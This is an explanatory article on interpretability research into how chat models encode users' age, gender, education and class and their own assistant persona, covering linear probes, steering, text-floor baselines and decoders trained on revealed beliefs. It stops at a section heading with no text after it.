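# How language models represent their users and their own assistant persona

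## What it means for a model to represent a user or a persona

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model trained to hold conversations as a helpful assistant. To produce a reply, it turns the conversation so far into long lists of numbers, called its internal activations. These carry information beyond the literal words, including the user's rough age, how much schooling they have had and what they hope to hear. The user model is the part of this information about the user that affects the answer. The activations also carry information about the character the model is playing, which by default after training is the Assistant persona. Researchers try to read both kinds of information from the activations, and to change the activations to see how this affects the model's answers.

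The research question goes back to an essay on interface design, *The System Model and the User Model* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). The essay describes a ChatGPT dialogue in Portuguese, a language in which a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms for the user, even after she asked for help choosing clothes for a formal event, but switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg guessed that the network contained a model of the user with a gender feature, and that the feature had flipped. Their other example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a user "You have not been a good user" and "I have been a good Bing." They called the network's model of the person the User Model and its model of itself the System Model, and proposed showing both on a dashboard. They deliberately defined the System Model loosely.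 It could include whether the system is writing fiction or news, which makes it broader than the Assistant persona, and they did not mean it to imply consciousness.

They also said that they had found no specific evidence of either model in any large system. They pointed out that the Portuguese example doesn't provide any, because a giant table of word statistics would also switch to feminine forms after "dress". Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for such evidence inside an open model. Researchers across the field still worry that word statistics alone could explain their results, and much of the method described below exists to address that problem.

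### A conversation is one text

A language model reads and writes a chat as a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. A base model learns to continue such sequences from a huge corpus of text, and developers then train it further on conversations. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, explains that each message has a role (system for standing instructions, user, or assistant) and that software joins the messages into one string, with special control tokens marking where each turn begins or ends. These markers are a convention, so two chat models built on the same base, Mistral-7B, can use different ones, and either would perform much worse with the wrong set.

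For many models, the input string ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. If a programmer leaves it out, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The same network can continue either speaker's text, so it processes the conversation as one document with two authors, the user and the Assistant.

### Why predicting text rewards guessing who wrote it

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the standard argument using a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, one third believe a different set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single, unnamed author, so many articles are coherent even though the encyclopedia as a whole is not. A model predicts the next proposition in an article best if it infers from the earlier ones which kind of author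 is writing.

Andreas trained a small recurrent network (an older design than today's transformers) on 10,000 such articles. A linear classifier could identify the type of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token, with 98% accuracy on new articles. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned to infer the author's type without being given labels for it, and the inferred type affected what it wrote.

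Andreas's argument is about authors. It extends to readers, because writers adapt to the people they write for: a good answer to a ten-year-old differs from a good answer to a chemist. In a chat the user is the author of some turns and the audience of the others, so a model has two reasons to keep track of them. (The persona selection model, a later hypothesis about where the Assistant comes from, applies similar reasoning to the other speaker.)

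Current models can infer a great deal about a writer. *Language Models Model Us*, a project from the winter of 2023–24, found that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic facts about people from their essays. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, with no web access and no list of candidates. The model named the reviewer in 55% of 15,000 cases, although the reviews had never been public. These results show what models can infer when asked. Finding out whether a model also makes such inferences unprompted, during a conversation about tax or headaches, and whether its answers then depend on them, requires examining its activations.

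### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the most useful activations to look at are those of the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a communication channel between layers. The stream at each token starts as a vector for the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream until a layer removes it. Attention, the part of each layer that connects tokens, copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the stream at the last token before the reply can hold information from a word three messages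 back.

In large models, the residual stream vector can have tens of thousands of entries. No single entry is special, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get the same behaviour. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are vectors in activation space along which some property varies. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that models represent concepts as directions of this kind. It has a fair amount of support, and most of the methods rely on it.

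The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. Collect activations from conversations that have the property and from conversations that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to read the property from labelled examples. It computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W has one row of weights for each class, b shifts the scores, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Steering goes the other way. While the model is running, the researcher replaces h with

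h′ = h + αv

and lets the later layers compute from the altered vector. The number α sets how hard to push, and a negative α pushes the opposite way.

This example uses two numbers per activation instead of thousands. Two conversations with children give (3, 6) and (5, 4), and two with adults give (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.6, 0.8). A new conversation with h = (2, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 along v. The children's average scores 6.4 and the adults' average scores 1.4. Because 2.8 is below the halfway point of 3.9, the method classifies the user as an adult. A probe with the row (0.6, 0.8) and shift −3.9 for "child", and zeros for "adult", gives a 25% probability that the user is a child.

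Steering with α = 5 changes the activation to (2, 2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 6), which scores 7.8 and raises the probe's probability to 98%. Deleting the direction instead means subtracting 2.8 × v from the original activation, which leaves (0.32, −0.24), a score of zero and a probability of 2%. This deletion makes the user read as more firmly adult rather than ageless, because a score of zero is on the adult side of the probe's boundary.

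Unlike the probe and the difference of means, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need someone to decide in advance which property to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of directions from a large dictionary, h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with only a few of the strengths f above zero at a time. Each dictionary entry is a sparse autoencoder feature. People label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the label is an interpretation. The rebuilt activations are also approximate. For one dictionary of 16,384 features for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the rebuilt activations and the originals, where 1 would mean an identical direction.

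### Decodable, used, believed

"The model represents the user's age" can mean that a researcher can decode age from the activations, that the model uses that information when it answers, or that the model attributes that age to this particular user. People often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the next, but each needs its own evidence.

The evidence that an attribute is **decodable** is a probe's accuracy on conversations it did not train on. That accuracy needs a baseline, because a flexible enough probe can memorise which words go with which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes one check, a control task that gives word types random labels and tests how well the same probe learns them. For user attributes, the more important comparison is the text floor, which is the accuracy a simple classifier reaches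 from the words of the conversation alone. For example, such a classifier could guess that a user is young because they mention homework and a bedtime.

Decoding can be accurate even without a language model's activations. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reran several well-known decoding experiments with static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers whatever its context. Averages of these vectors, which ignore word order, could identify which of twelve emotions a character in a story was feeling, even though the stories avoided naming the emotion (AUC 0.84 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The language models kept clear advantages on several tests, so the activations do add something, but an accuracy figure alone doesn't show how much.

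Showing that a representation is **used** requires an intervention, which means changing the activation and checking whether the answer changes. In the toy example, suppose that the next layer picks its vocabulary from the first number alone. Raising the second number by 5 gives (2, 7), and the probe now gives a 95% probability that the user is a child, but the answer stays the same because the first number is still 2. The probe detects real information in the activation that the model doesn't use.

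In real models, a direction that distinguishes two kinds of prompt can have little control over behavior. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether a gain or loss in a prompt was unrealized or already settled, a difference that changes how much risk people take. They built a difference-of-means direction from 756 matched pairs of prompts in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and it also separated new prompts. When they steered the model with it, the median change in wagers was zero at every strength, and the average wager rose slightly whether they steered forwards or backwards. Tiwari and colleagues found more mixed results for a truth probe. Of the 100 sparse autoencoder features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Removing sixteen features from both lists flipped 13%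 of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones. Results also vary by model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that directions that could be used to identify a relation reasonably well in Qwen3 14B often had little control over its predictions, while two Llama models did relatively well on both measures.

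Negative results also need careful interpretation. A failed steering experiment rules out only one direction, at one layer, applied in one way, and the model may still use the property through some other route. A failed probe is also inconclusive. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes activations in object-counting vision models from which probes recover little about the count, although swapping them flips the answer. Strong steering can also break the output. Walsh and Barkett asked for exactly two whole numbers, and at one steering strength 106 of 216 replies to one group of prompts didn't comply. Tiwari and colleagues interpret a flipped answer only if the model still gives a valid True or False.

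For a model to **believe** something about its user, it must attribute that property to the user. If a teacher asks for a lesson plan for eight-year-olds, a probe may well find "child" in the activations, and steering along that direction may well make the answer simpler. The property is then decodable and used, even though the model has not mistaken the teacher for a child. In the lecture *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (2024), Viégas and Wattenberg tested for this by comparing "I have a Rolls-Royce" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce", and did the same with a range of cheaper and more expensive cars. Both versions name the same brand, but only the first reveals much about the speaker's wealth, so a probe that responds equally to both is detecting the words rather than a belief about the user.

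A belief should also respond to evidence and affect answers on more than one topic. Andreas defines it, roughly, as the part of an agent's internal state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed. If a user corrects a wrong guess about their age, that state should change. If the model takes the user to be retired, that should affect its answers about pensions, exercise and train fares, even when the question doesn't mention age. A model's revealed belief is what it takes to be true of the user, judged from such answers. Andreas adds that a language model trained on many people's incompatible opinions has no beliefs as a whole, only those of the agents it is modelling in a given context. On that view, a belief about the user belongs to the Assistant as the model plays it in one conversation.

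Such a belief can be false, which affects how one should grade a probe. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its writer: a male of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The teenager's answer was formal and hedged. Claude Fable 5 placed it correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 did so in only 4 of 42 and mostly gave it to the 28-year-old. Three short texts can't show how common the mistake is, but they do separate the writer's age, the impression the wording gives, and the age the model infers. If a probe trained on true ages predicted 17 from DeepSeek V4's activations for that answer, it would be right about the writer but would miss the age the model had inferred.

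## Reading age, gender, education and class with linear probes

Training a probe to read a user's age takes thousands of conversations in which someone has recorded how old the user is, and chat logs rarely include that. Chen and colleagues therefore had language models play the users. They wanted to know why chatbots seem to tailor their answers to the person asking, and sometimes give worse ones to people who come across as less educated. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, wrote conversations in which the user was, for example, a child or a college graduate, and the assigned role served as the label. The dataset has between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each of four attributes:

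- Age: child, adolescent, adult or older adult
- Gender: female or male
- Education: some education, high school, or college and beyond
- Socioeconomic status: lower, middle or upper

A role-playing model writes its text to fit the role, so in these conversations the user's identity, the clues in the wording and the conclusion a sensible reader would draw almost always agree. This makes the labels reliable, but it also makes it hard to tell which of the three a probe has learned to detect.

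### Reading probes and control probes

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probe on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2-Chat. For a reading probe, they added "I think the age of this user is" after the conversation and took the activations at the last token. To continue the sentence, the model has to gather its information about the user's age at that token, which makes the age easier to decode. But ordinary chats don't include such a sentence, so a direction learned there may not be the one the model relies on when it writes an answer. For a control probe, they took the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies.

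On conversations outside the training set, the reading probes reached an accuracy of 0.98 for age, 0.94 for gender, 0.96 for education and 0.97 for socioeconomic status. The control probes reached 0.96, 0.91, 0.93 and 0.95. Guessing would give about 0.25 for age, 0.5 for gender and 0.33 for the other two.

Accuracy rises through the early layers and stays high from about the middle of the network onwards. A later replication on Llama-3.2-3B, with 600 of the age conversations, produced the same curve. Before the first layer, the last token's activation contains nothing from the rest of the conversation, so a probe there can only perform at chance. Accuracy would rise as attention copied in information from earlier tokens even if the model inferred nothing from it, so the rise alone doesn't show that the model gradually infers the user's age.

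Although the control probes scored slightly lower, Chen and colleagues used them for steering. The direction was the probe's row of weights for the target class, and they added it at several layers before comparing the model's answers to the same request under different settings. Steering toward lower status, for instance, can make the model leave the more expensive flights out of its travel suggestions, although the user has said nothing about a budget. (They also built the readings and the controls into a dashboard for users.)

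In *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), Chen, Wu and colleagues repeated the work on several open-weight models. They found linear directions for the same four attributes, and steering changed the output of every model they tested. They used a causal mediation analysis, which splits the path from user to answer into two links. They measured the first link, from the attribute in the text to the representation, with probes, and also deleted single words from the user's message to see how much the probe's prediction changed. They measured the second link, from the representation to the answer, by steering.

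Across 120 requests, steering had the same effect on the output as telling the model the attribute. When Chen and colleagues gradually raised the user's represented status, the model suggested gradually more expensive items. They also tested the gender probe, without retraining it, on Reddit comments by real people who had reported their gender, and it was right 89.5% of the time. The dataset originally included non-binary users, but the researchers removed them because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers had numerous problems, such as confusing non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

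### Which cues move the estimate

An August 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tested which cues probes rely on, which accuracy alone doesn't show. The probes were built using Chen and colleagues' method. The experimenter started with 48 neutral messages on topics such as travel, cooking and tech support, changed exactly one feature of a message at a time, and recorded how much the probe's scores changed. This produced 520 pairs of messages.

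The gender probe gives a neutral message a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. When a probability is already close to 1, even a strong cue can raise it only slightly, so cues are easier to compare in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), the scale on which a linear probe adds up its evidence. On that scale, 0.94 is +2.75. "As a dad of three" raises the probability to 0.996, or +5.5, and "as a mum of three" lowers it to 0.50, or 0. Both phrases therefore shift the estimate by 2.75, in opposite directions. The "mum" message only reaches even odds because the probe's estimate for a neutral message is already so far toward male.

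The number doesn't establish that Llama takes every unknown user for a man, because a two-class probe has to divide all the probability between its classes. Its starting point also depends partly on the shift term b, which is fitted to the role-played conversations. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) added a "no information" class to its probes, which they consistently predicted after an introduction that disclosed nothing. In OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probes mostly continued to predict it through neutral small talk, although for age the Llama and Gemma 2 9B probes drifted to "child". Still, one-line messages don't fully explain the lean toward male, because Chen and colleagues also found their probes misclassifying women as men, on a different model and in longer conversations.

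Adding a single emoji moved the gender score more reliably than any other kind of edit. The average shift was 0.62 in log-odds, compared with 0.035 for random edits. That is much less than the 2.75 for "mum of three", but it changed the predicted gender in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. The effect was 89% as large when the emoji was in the middle of the message instead of at the end. Grammar was the strongest stylistic cue for education. More complex sentences raised the estimate, while typos, missing punctuation and writing in lowercase sometimes lowered it. Luxury terms such as "five-star" changed the predicted class in 6 of 10 pairs, but budget terms such as "cheapest" did so in only 1 of 16. British spelling and expanded contractions had almost no effect on any of the estimates.

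The experimenter then retrained the probes on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The pattern of sensitivities closely matched the original (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92). The models may have learned the same associations about people, or the probes may have picked up patterns in the GPT-3.5 conversations they were trained on. If GPT-3.5 gave its female characters more emojis, for example, every probe would learn to associate emojis with women, whichever model supplied the activations.

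One result suggests that the gender probe responds partly to masculine words, no matter whom they describe. "My husband and I" scores 0.97 male, higher than both the neutral message and "My wife and I" (0.95). Most people who write "my husband and I" are women, so a probe that tracked the model's view of the user should have scored it as less male than the neutral message. These are single phrases with close scores, though, and the order may not hold with more phrases.

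*It's How You Ask* (2026) also found that gendered wording was much easier to decode than the gender of the name a message was signed with. It used the same Llama model and 2,068 texts that ended in a sign-off name. A probe could tell wording associated with women from wording associated with men with 98.8% accuracy, but accuracy on the gender of the name peaked at 71.7%. A probe trained to detect gender from role-played chat could therefore easily learn the style of the messages instead.

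### When the user changes

A model's belief about the user should change when a different person takes over the conversation. Another experiment on Llama-3.2-3B tested this with an age probe at layer 20 of 28. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations with five user messages, the first two from one age group and the last three from another, covering every ordered pair of the four groups. In some, the user announces the change. For example, a child asking about dinosaurs goes to bed, and his mother introduces herself. In others, the user changes without explanation, as when a request for a memo on project deadlines follows a message about a teddy bear who might be a pirate.

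When a change of user was announced, the probe's estimate of the user's age group changed almost at once. Without an announcement, the estimate took between zero and two turns on average to change, depending on the new user's age group, with no delay when the new user was an adolescent. In one unannounced switch from a child to an adult, the probe still rated "adolescent" most likely at the adult's second message.

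So the estimate responds to new evidence, as a belief should. But the words change when the user does, so a classifier that counted words and gave more weight to recent ones would also switch within a turn or two. It might well pass through "adolescent" on the way, since a mixture of childish and adult vocabulary falls between the two.

When asked directly for the user's age group in the same experiment, the model mostly answered "child", regardless of the true group, even though the best probes reached about 95% accuracy. Steering layer 20 toward the correct group improved the answers. The model may contain an accurate estimate that it has trouble reporting. Alternatively, the probe may read age-related information that the model doesn't normally treat as a fact about the user, and steering may cause it to do so.

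### How much the words alone give away

The text floor is the obvious check on all of this. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) computed it for the conversations that Chen and colleagues released, as part of a general method for interpreting probe scores.

The method places each score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a predictor can reach from a restricted description of the input, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score that any predictor could reach from the full input. For a numerical target T and a restricted description O, Garg defines the floor as the share of the target's variance that O can account for:

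floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. For targets that are classes, such as gender, accuracy takes the place of explained variance. The normalised score is then

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

U is 0 when a probe matches the floor, 1 when it recovers everything the input contains, and negative when it does worse than the floor. The last case can happen because activations may lose information that the words contain.

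Published probes can pass this test. An earlier study trained probes to predict the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2's activations. The letters in a place's name alone explain a surprisingly high 0.61 of the variance, but the probe on the largest model explained 0.91. With the ceiling at 1, U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77, so the activations contain a good deal of information that a classifier can't learn from spelling.

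For the user attributes, Garg's floor is a simple linear classifier that sees the frequencies of words, word pairs and short strings of letters. Garg set its results beside the accuracies that Chen and colleagues had published:

| Attribute | Text floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe | U for the reading probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
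| Education | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Every reading probe's accuracy is within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe's is below the floor. Gender is the most favourable case for the probes. The rounded figures give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25, while Garg's 0.27 comes from the unrounded floor. The estimate that the probe recovers a quarter of what the words leave unexplained is very uncertain. U is 0.45 if the true floor is at the bottom of its interval, 0.89, and zero if it is at the top, 0.94. A gap of two points is between 12 and 18 test conversations, and the floor and the probe may not have been tested on the same ones. Garg therefore prefers to compare the raw accuracies here.

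(Setting the ceiling to 1 is also a simplification, since nobody can measure the true ceiling for these conversations. It can only lower a positive U. A better text classifier would lower U as well, by raising the floor.)

A classifier that saw only the user's turns scored 0.91 to 0.98, as high as one that saw the whole conversation, so this accuracy doesn't depend on the assistant's replies. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for status. Garg concludes that part of the signal is the style of the model that wrote the text. This is convincing for age and status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's own conversations scores 0.93 and 0.97. For gender it scores only 0.77, almost the same as the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, so the user's gender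 was apparently just harder to tell in the conversations Llama-2-Chat wrote.

The published accuracies therefore can't establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model, and Garg points out that they can't show it lacks one either. Everything in a model's activations comes from the text, so a model that inferred the user's age would have to use the same clues as the word counter. Both would get the right answer, so a probe's accuracy can't show whether the model has inferred the age or only retained the clues.

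### Training on statements and testing on hints

A probe should be tested on text that reveals the attribute to a reader with general knowledge, but not to a classifier trained only on the probe's training examples. Garg suggests using data where the wording doesn't cue the attribute, but taken literally this would leave the model with nothing to infer from. An alternative is to train the probe on one kind of clue and test it on another. Garg's own figures show that this can work well for a different property, whether a statement is true. A word-based classifier trained on number comparisons was at chance on Spanish–English translations (0.49), while published probes on Llama-2 made the same transfer with 97% accuracy.

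Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained linear probes to read user attributes in four newer models. The training data were 2,500 synthetic messages in which users stated their gender, race and class outright, plus 500 ordinary questions that disclosed nothing. The disclosures also mentioned someone else with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour of a poor user, so the probes had to learn which attributes belonged to the user. They then ran the probes on messages that stated no attributes.

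In Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter French model, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names almost perfectly (AUC 0.989). When users mentioned one of 50 occupations, the gender scores correlated with the share of women in that job in US labour statistics, with rank correlations of 0.87 in Qwen3 14B, 0.82 in GPT-OSS 20B and 0.79 in Magistral. The class scores correlated less strongly with wages, at 0.70 in GPT-OSS and about 0.4 in the other two models.

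A word counter trained only on sentences like "I'm a woman" would have no basis for scoring Connor or a nanny, so these results are harder to attribute to wording than the role-played ones. They could still reflect word associations that a word counter lacks. Static word vectors, which Barenholtz used to decode emotions, also associate names and jobs with genders, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti describe their findings as an extension of earlier work on those vectors. A high "female" score for "I work as a nanny" could be a reasonable guess about the speaker or an association with the word "nanny". The Rolls-Royce comparison would separate the two here as well. If the score is a guess about the user, "my neighbour is a nanny" should not affect it.

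Neplenbroek and colleagues had already objected that Chen and colleagues' conversations convey the attribute mostly through stereotypes, so the effect of stereotypes can't be isolated. They trained their probes on template introductions, then had simulated users ask about foods (such as miso soup), drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with a particular group. After conversations with stereotypically Asian content and no stated race, the Gemma probe classified 98.8% of users as Asian, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. Both models received the same user messages, so the gap between them must come from the models themselves, their replies in the conversation, or how well each probe generalizes to new material.

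All of these users are artificial. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on real conversations with people who had reported their own demographics, and found that the probes beat simple baselines only slightly.

### What the steering tests add

Steering with a probe's direction can change what the model writes, which a text classifier can't do even if it matches the probe's accuracy. When Chen and colleagues pushed the activations toward higher status, the suggested prices rose step by step. This showed that the later layers respond to that direction in a way that makes sense for a richer user. If the probe had found only leftover traces of vocabulary, the prices probably wouldn't have risen.

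Steering doesn't establish whether the direction represents the user. As with the teacher's lesson plan, a push toward "child" might simplify the answer without making the model attribute an age to anyone. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested this more directly by having the model guess whether the speaker's parents came from France or Nigeria, whether the speaker was named Luna or Max, and whether the speaker lived in Manhattan or the South Bronx. As they increased the steering strength along the race, gender and class directions, the guesses moved steadily from one option to the other. Because such questions strongly encourage the model to rely on stereotypes, the results show that it can use the directions to guess about the user when asked, but they are weaker evidence that it does so during other tasks, such as planning a holiday.

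Another difficulty is that strong steering may have effects that ordinary variation along the same direction never has. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues studied users who stated one identity and then talked about things that people associate with another. Steering back toward the stated identity worked well by their main measure. In more than 77% of conversations, the model gave the stated group the highest probability as the next word after "I think the gender of this user is". But they had trained the probes at the end of that same sentence, where the group's name comes next, so steering may partly have just made that word more likely. At high strengths, the model's answers broke down until they consisted only of the group's name. Steering toward "no information" generally failed to fix the answers, which mentioned the stereotyped group even more often than before.

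A stronger test leaves the cue in the text and cancels only its effect on the representation. If the answer then reverts, the cue must have affected it through that representation. The August 2026 experimenter tried this once, with a user who asks how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. The gender probe gave the original message a 0.88 probability of coming from a man. Adding one emoji changed the reading to a 0.90 probability of coming from a woman, and the answer began to dwell on anxiety and reassurance. When the experimenter kept the emoji but steered the activations back toward male, the talk of anxiety disappeared. This is what we would expect if the model used its representation of the user's gender to shape the answer, but the evidence so far is a single request to a small model.

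## Extracting what the model believes about the user

A model that mistakes a 17-year-old for a 28-year-old will give advice suited to a 28-year-old. To explain that advice, a researcher needs to know what age the model inferred. Surveying users can't reveal this, so the labels for training a probe have to come from the model.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, 2025) took its labels from the model's behaviour. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) took them from the model's answers to direct questions about the user. Both teams then trained a tool to recover the labels from the model's activations, and changed the activations to test whether the model's answers changed to match.

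### Measuring a revealed belief

If a user asks "What nationality do you think I am?", the model may refuse or hedge. Choi and colleagues instead ask questions that are hard to answer without assuming something about the user, such as where to renew a driving licence. If the model directs the user to a renewal centre in Tokyo, it has assumed that the user lives in Japan.

The procedure starts with a conversation and adds a follow-up question of this kind. The model answers it several times, and a second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judges each answer. The judge chooses which value of the attribute the assistant assumed, from a list that includes "none of the above". Choi and colleagues repeat the judging with the options in different orders and average the results:

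p(a) = average, over answers and option orders, of the judge's probability for value a

This distribution is the model's revealed belief about the attribute.

Measuring what a model believes about a user requires a baseline, because models make assumptions even without information about the user. Choi and colleagues studied Llama 3.1, which assumes by default that people live in the United States, so an answer that suits an American is weak evidence that the model inferred anything about the user. They therefore also ask each question without any information about the user, and count a belief only if p(a), the probability of the answer, exceeds this baseline.

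The follow-up question can also bias the model's answer. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, the main character was almost always female. For real conversations, where clues about the user are subtle, they found only two requests that weren't heavily biased, one for a Wikipedia-style infobox about the user and one for the user's obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only in the smaller of two models.

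The model may also put the clues about the user together for the first time when it writes the obituary, since it has the whole conversation available by then. In that case, the belief can't have shaped its earlier advice about credit card debt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection to using follow-up questions to find out whether a model suspects that it is being tested.

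### Training a decoder on revealed beliefs

Choi and colleagues wanted a tool that could answer questions about any attribute without a new probe for each. They used LatentQA, a method from Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) that trains one language model, the decoder, to answer plain-language questions about the activations of another, the subject.

Training it took many examples, so Choi and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, SynthSys, covering 80 user attributes with 3 to 20 possible values each. Every example pairs a system prompt that reveals an attribute with a user question whose answer should depend on it. In one, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user asks how many calories to eat each day. They kept a pair only if the model's revealed belief matched the attribute in the system prompt. That left 78,964 of 399,232 candidates for the 8-billion-parameter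 version of Llama 3.1, and 109,514 of 421,632 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Some of the rejected pairs were poor examples, but every system prompt revealed the attribute, and in most cases the model's answer didn't clearly reflect it.

The decoder starts as a copy of the subject, with a small set of extra weights to train. For each example, Choi and colleagues:

- run the subject on the system prompt and the user's question
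- record its activations at the tokens of the user's question only
- insert these into the decoder in place of a row of question marks
- add a question, such as what the model thinks the user's nationality is
- train the decoder to give the answer that matches the revealed belief

Leaving out the activations at the system prompt keeps the decoder from reading the sentence about exercise directly from them. The decoder has to rely on whatever the subject's attention has carried forward into the question about calories.

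To test the decoder on attributes it had never seen, they left six, including gender, age group and marital status, out of training. They also tested it on two other datasets. SelfDescribe, their second synthetic set, has users describe themselves in stereotyped ways without naming the attribute. For example, one user says they can't start the day without kimchi stew. PRISM contains real conversations with people who had filled in a demographic survey.

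On PRISM, the decoder for the 8-billion-parameter model matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief more often, 73% of the time. It also predicted that belief better than a linear probe trained on the true genders of other PRISM users, even though the decoder had never trained on PRISM conversations. The model's beliefs were wrong often enough for the choice of label to matter, so probes trained on true attributes, as is usual, can misrepresent what a model has inferred.

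None of these accuracies is high, since guessing "male" or "female" at random would be right about half the time. The 73% covers only conversations where the infobox and the obituary agreed on a gender, so it leaves out those where the model's belief was least stable. Training a text classifier on the same revealed beliefs would show how much of the 73% accuracy can be achieved from the words alone.

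Asking directly worked much worse with the larger model. Its decoder matched the true gender 47% of the time, while the model's own answers matched it 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with a multiple-choice question. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. The comparison is better evidence for that than evidence that the decoder works, because 47% is no better than a coin toss between male and female.

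### When a decoder reads well but can't steer

A decoder could match the model's behaviour by detecting something that merely accompanies the belief. Choi and colleagues therefore require that the decoder's answers match the belief revealed by the model's behaviour (consistency), and that changing the activations until the decoder gives a different answer also changes that behaviour (control).

To test control, they might take a user whom the model places in Switzerland and try to move the belief to Lebanon. They write ten questions with answers that fit a Lebanese user, and then adjust the subject's activations h in 20 small steps to increase

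average of log p(answer | question, h)

where p is the probability that the decoder gives to the desired answer. They then put the altered activations back into the subject and check which country its own output implies.

The outcome depended on which activations the decoder used. With a decoder that used every layer, the subject's behaviour usually moved to the new value. A decoder that used only layer 15, near the middle of the network, read the activations about as well, and its answer changed just as readily, but the subject's behaviour changed much less. The single-layer decoder's answer can therefore change to "man" while the model still treats the user as a woman.

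One possible reason is that the adjustment is optimized to change the decoder's answer, which it can do through quirks of the decoder that don't affect the subject model. Another is that an edit at layer 15 leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so later tokens can still copy the original attribute from them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because a third decoder took in the keys and values at every layer, which are the vectors that attention uses to find and copy information, and it also read the attribute well but failed to steer the model.

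Choi and colleagues also found that changing a decoder's training data could affect reading and steering differently. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general examples was almost perfectly accurate on SelfDescribe but worse at steering. One trained on SynthSys without the filter for revealed belief was less accurate but equally good at steering. A decoder's accuracy therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether the subject model uses the information the decoder detects.

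### Starting from individual neurons

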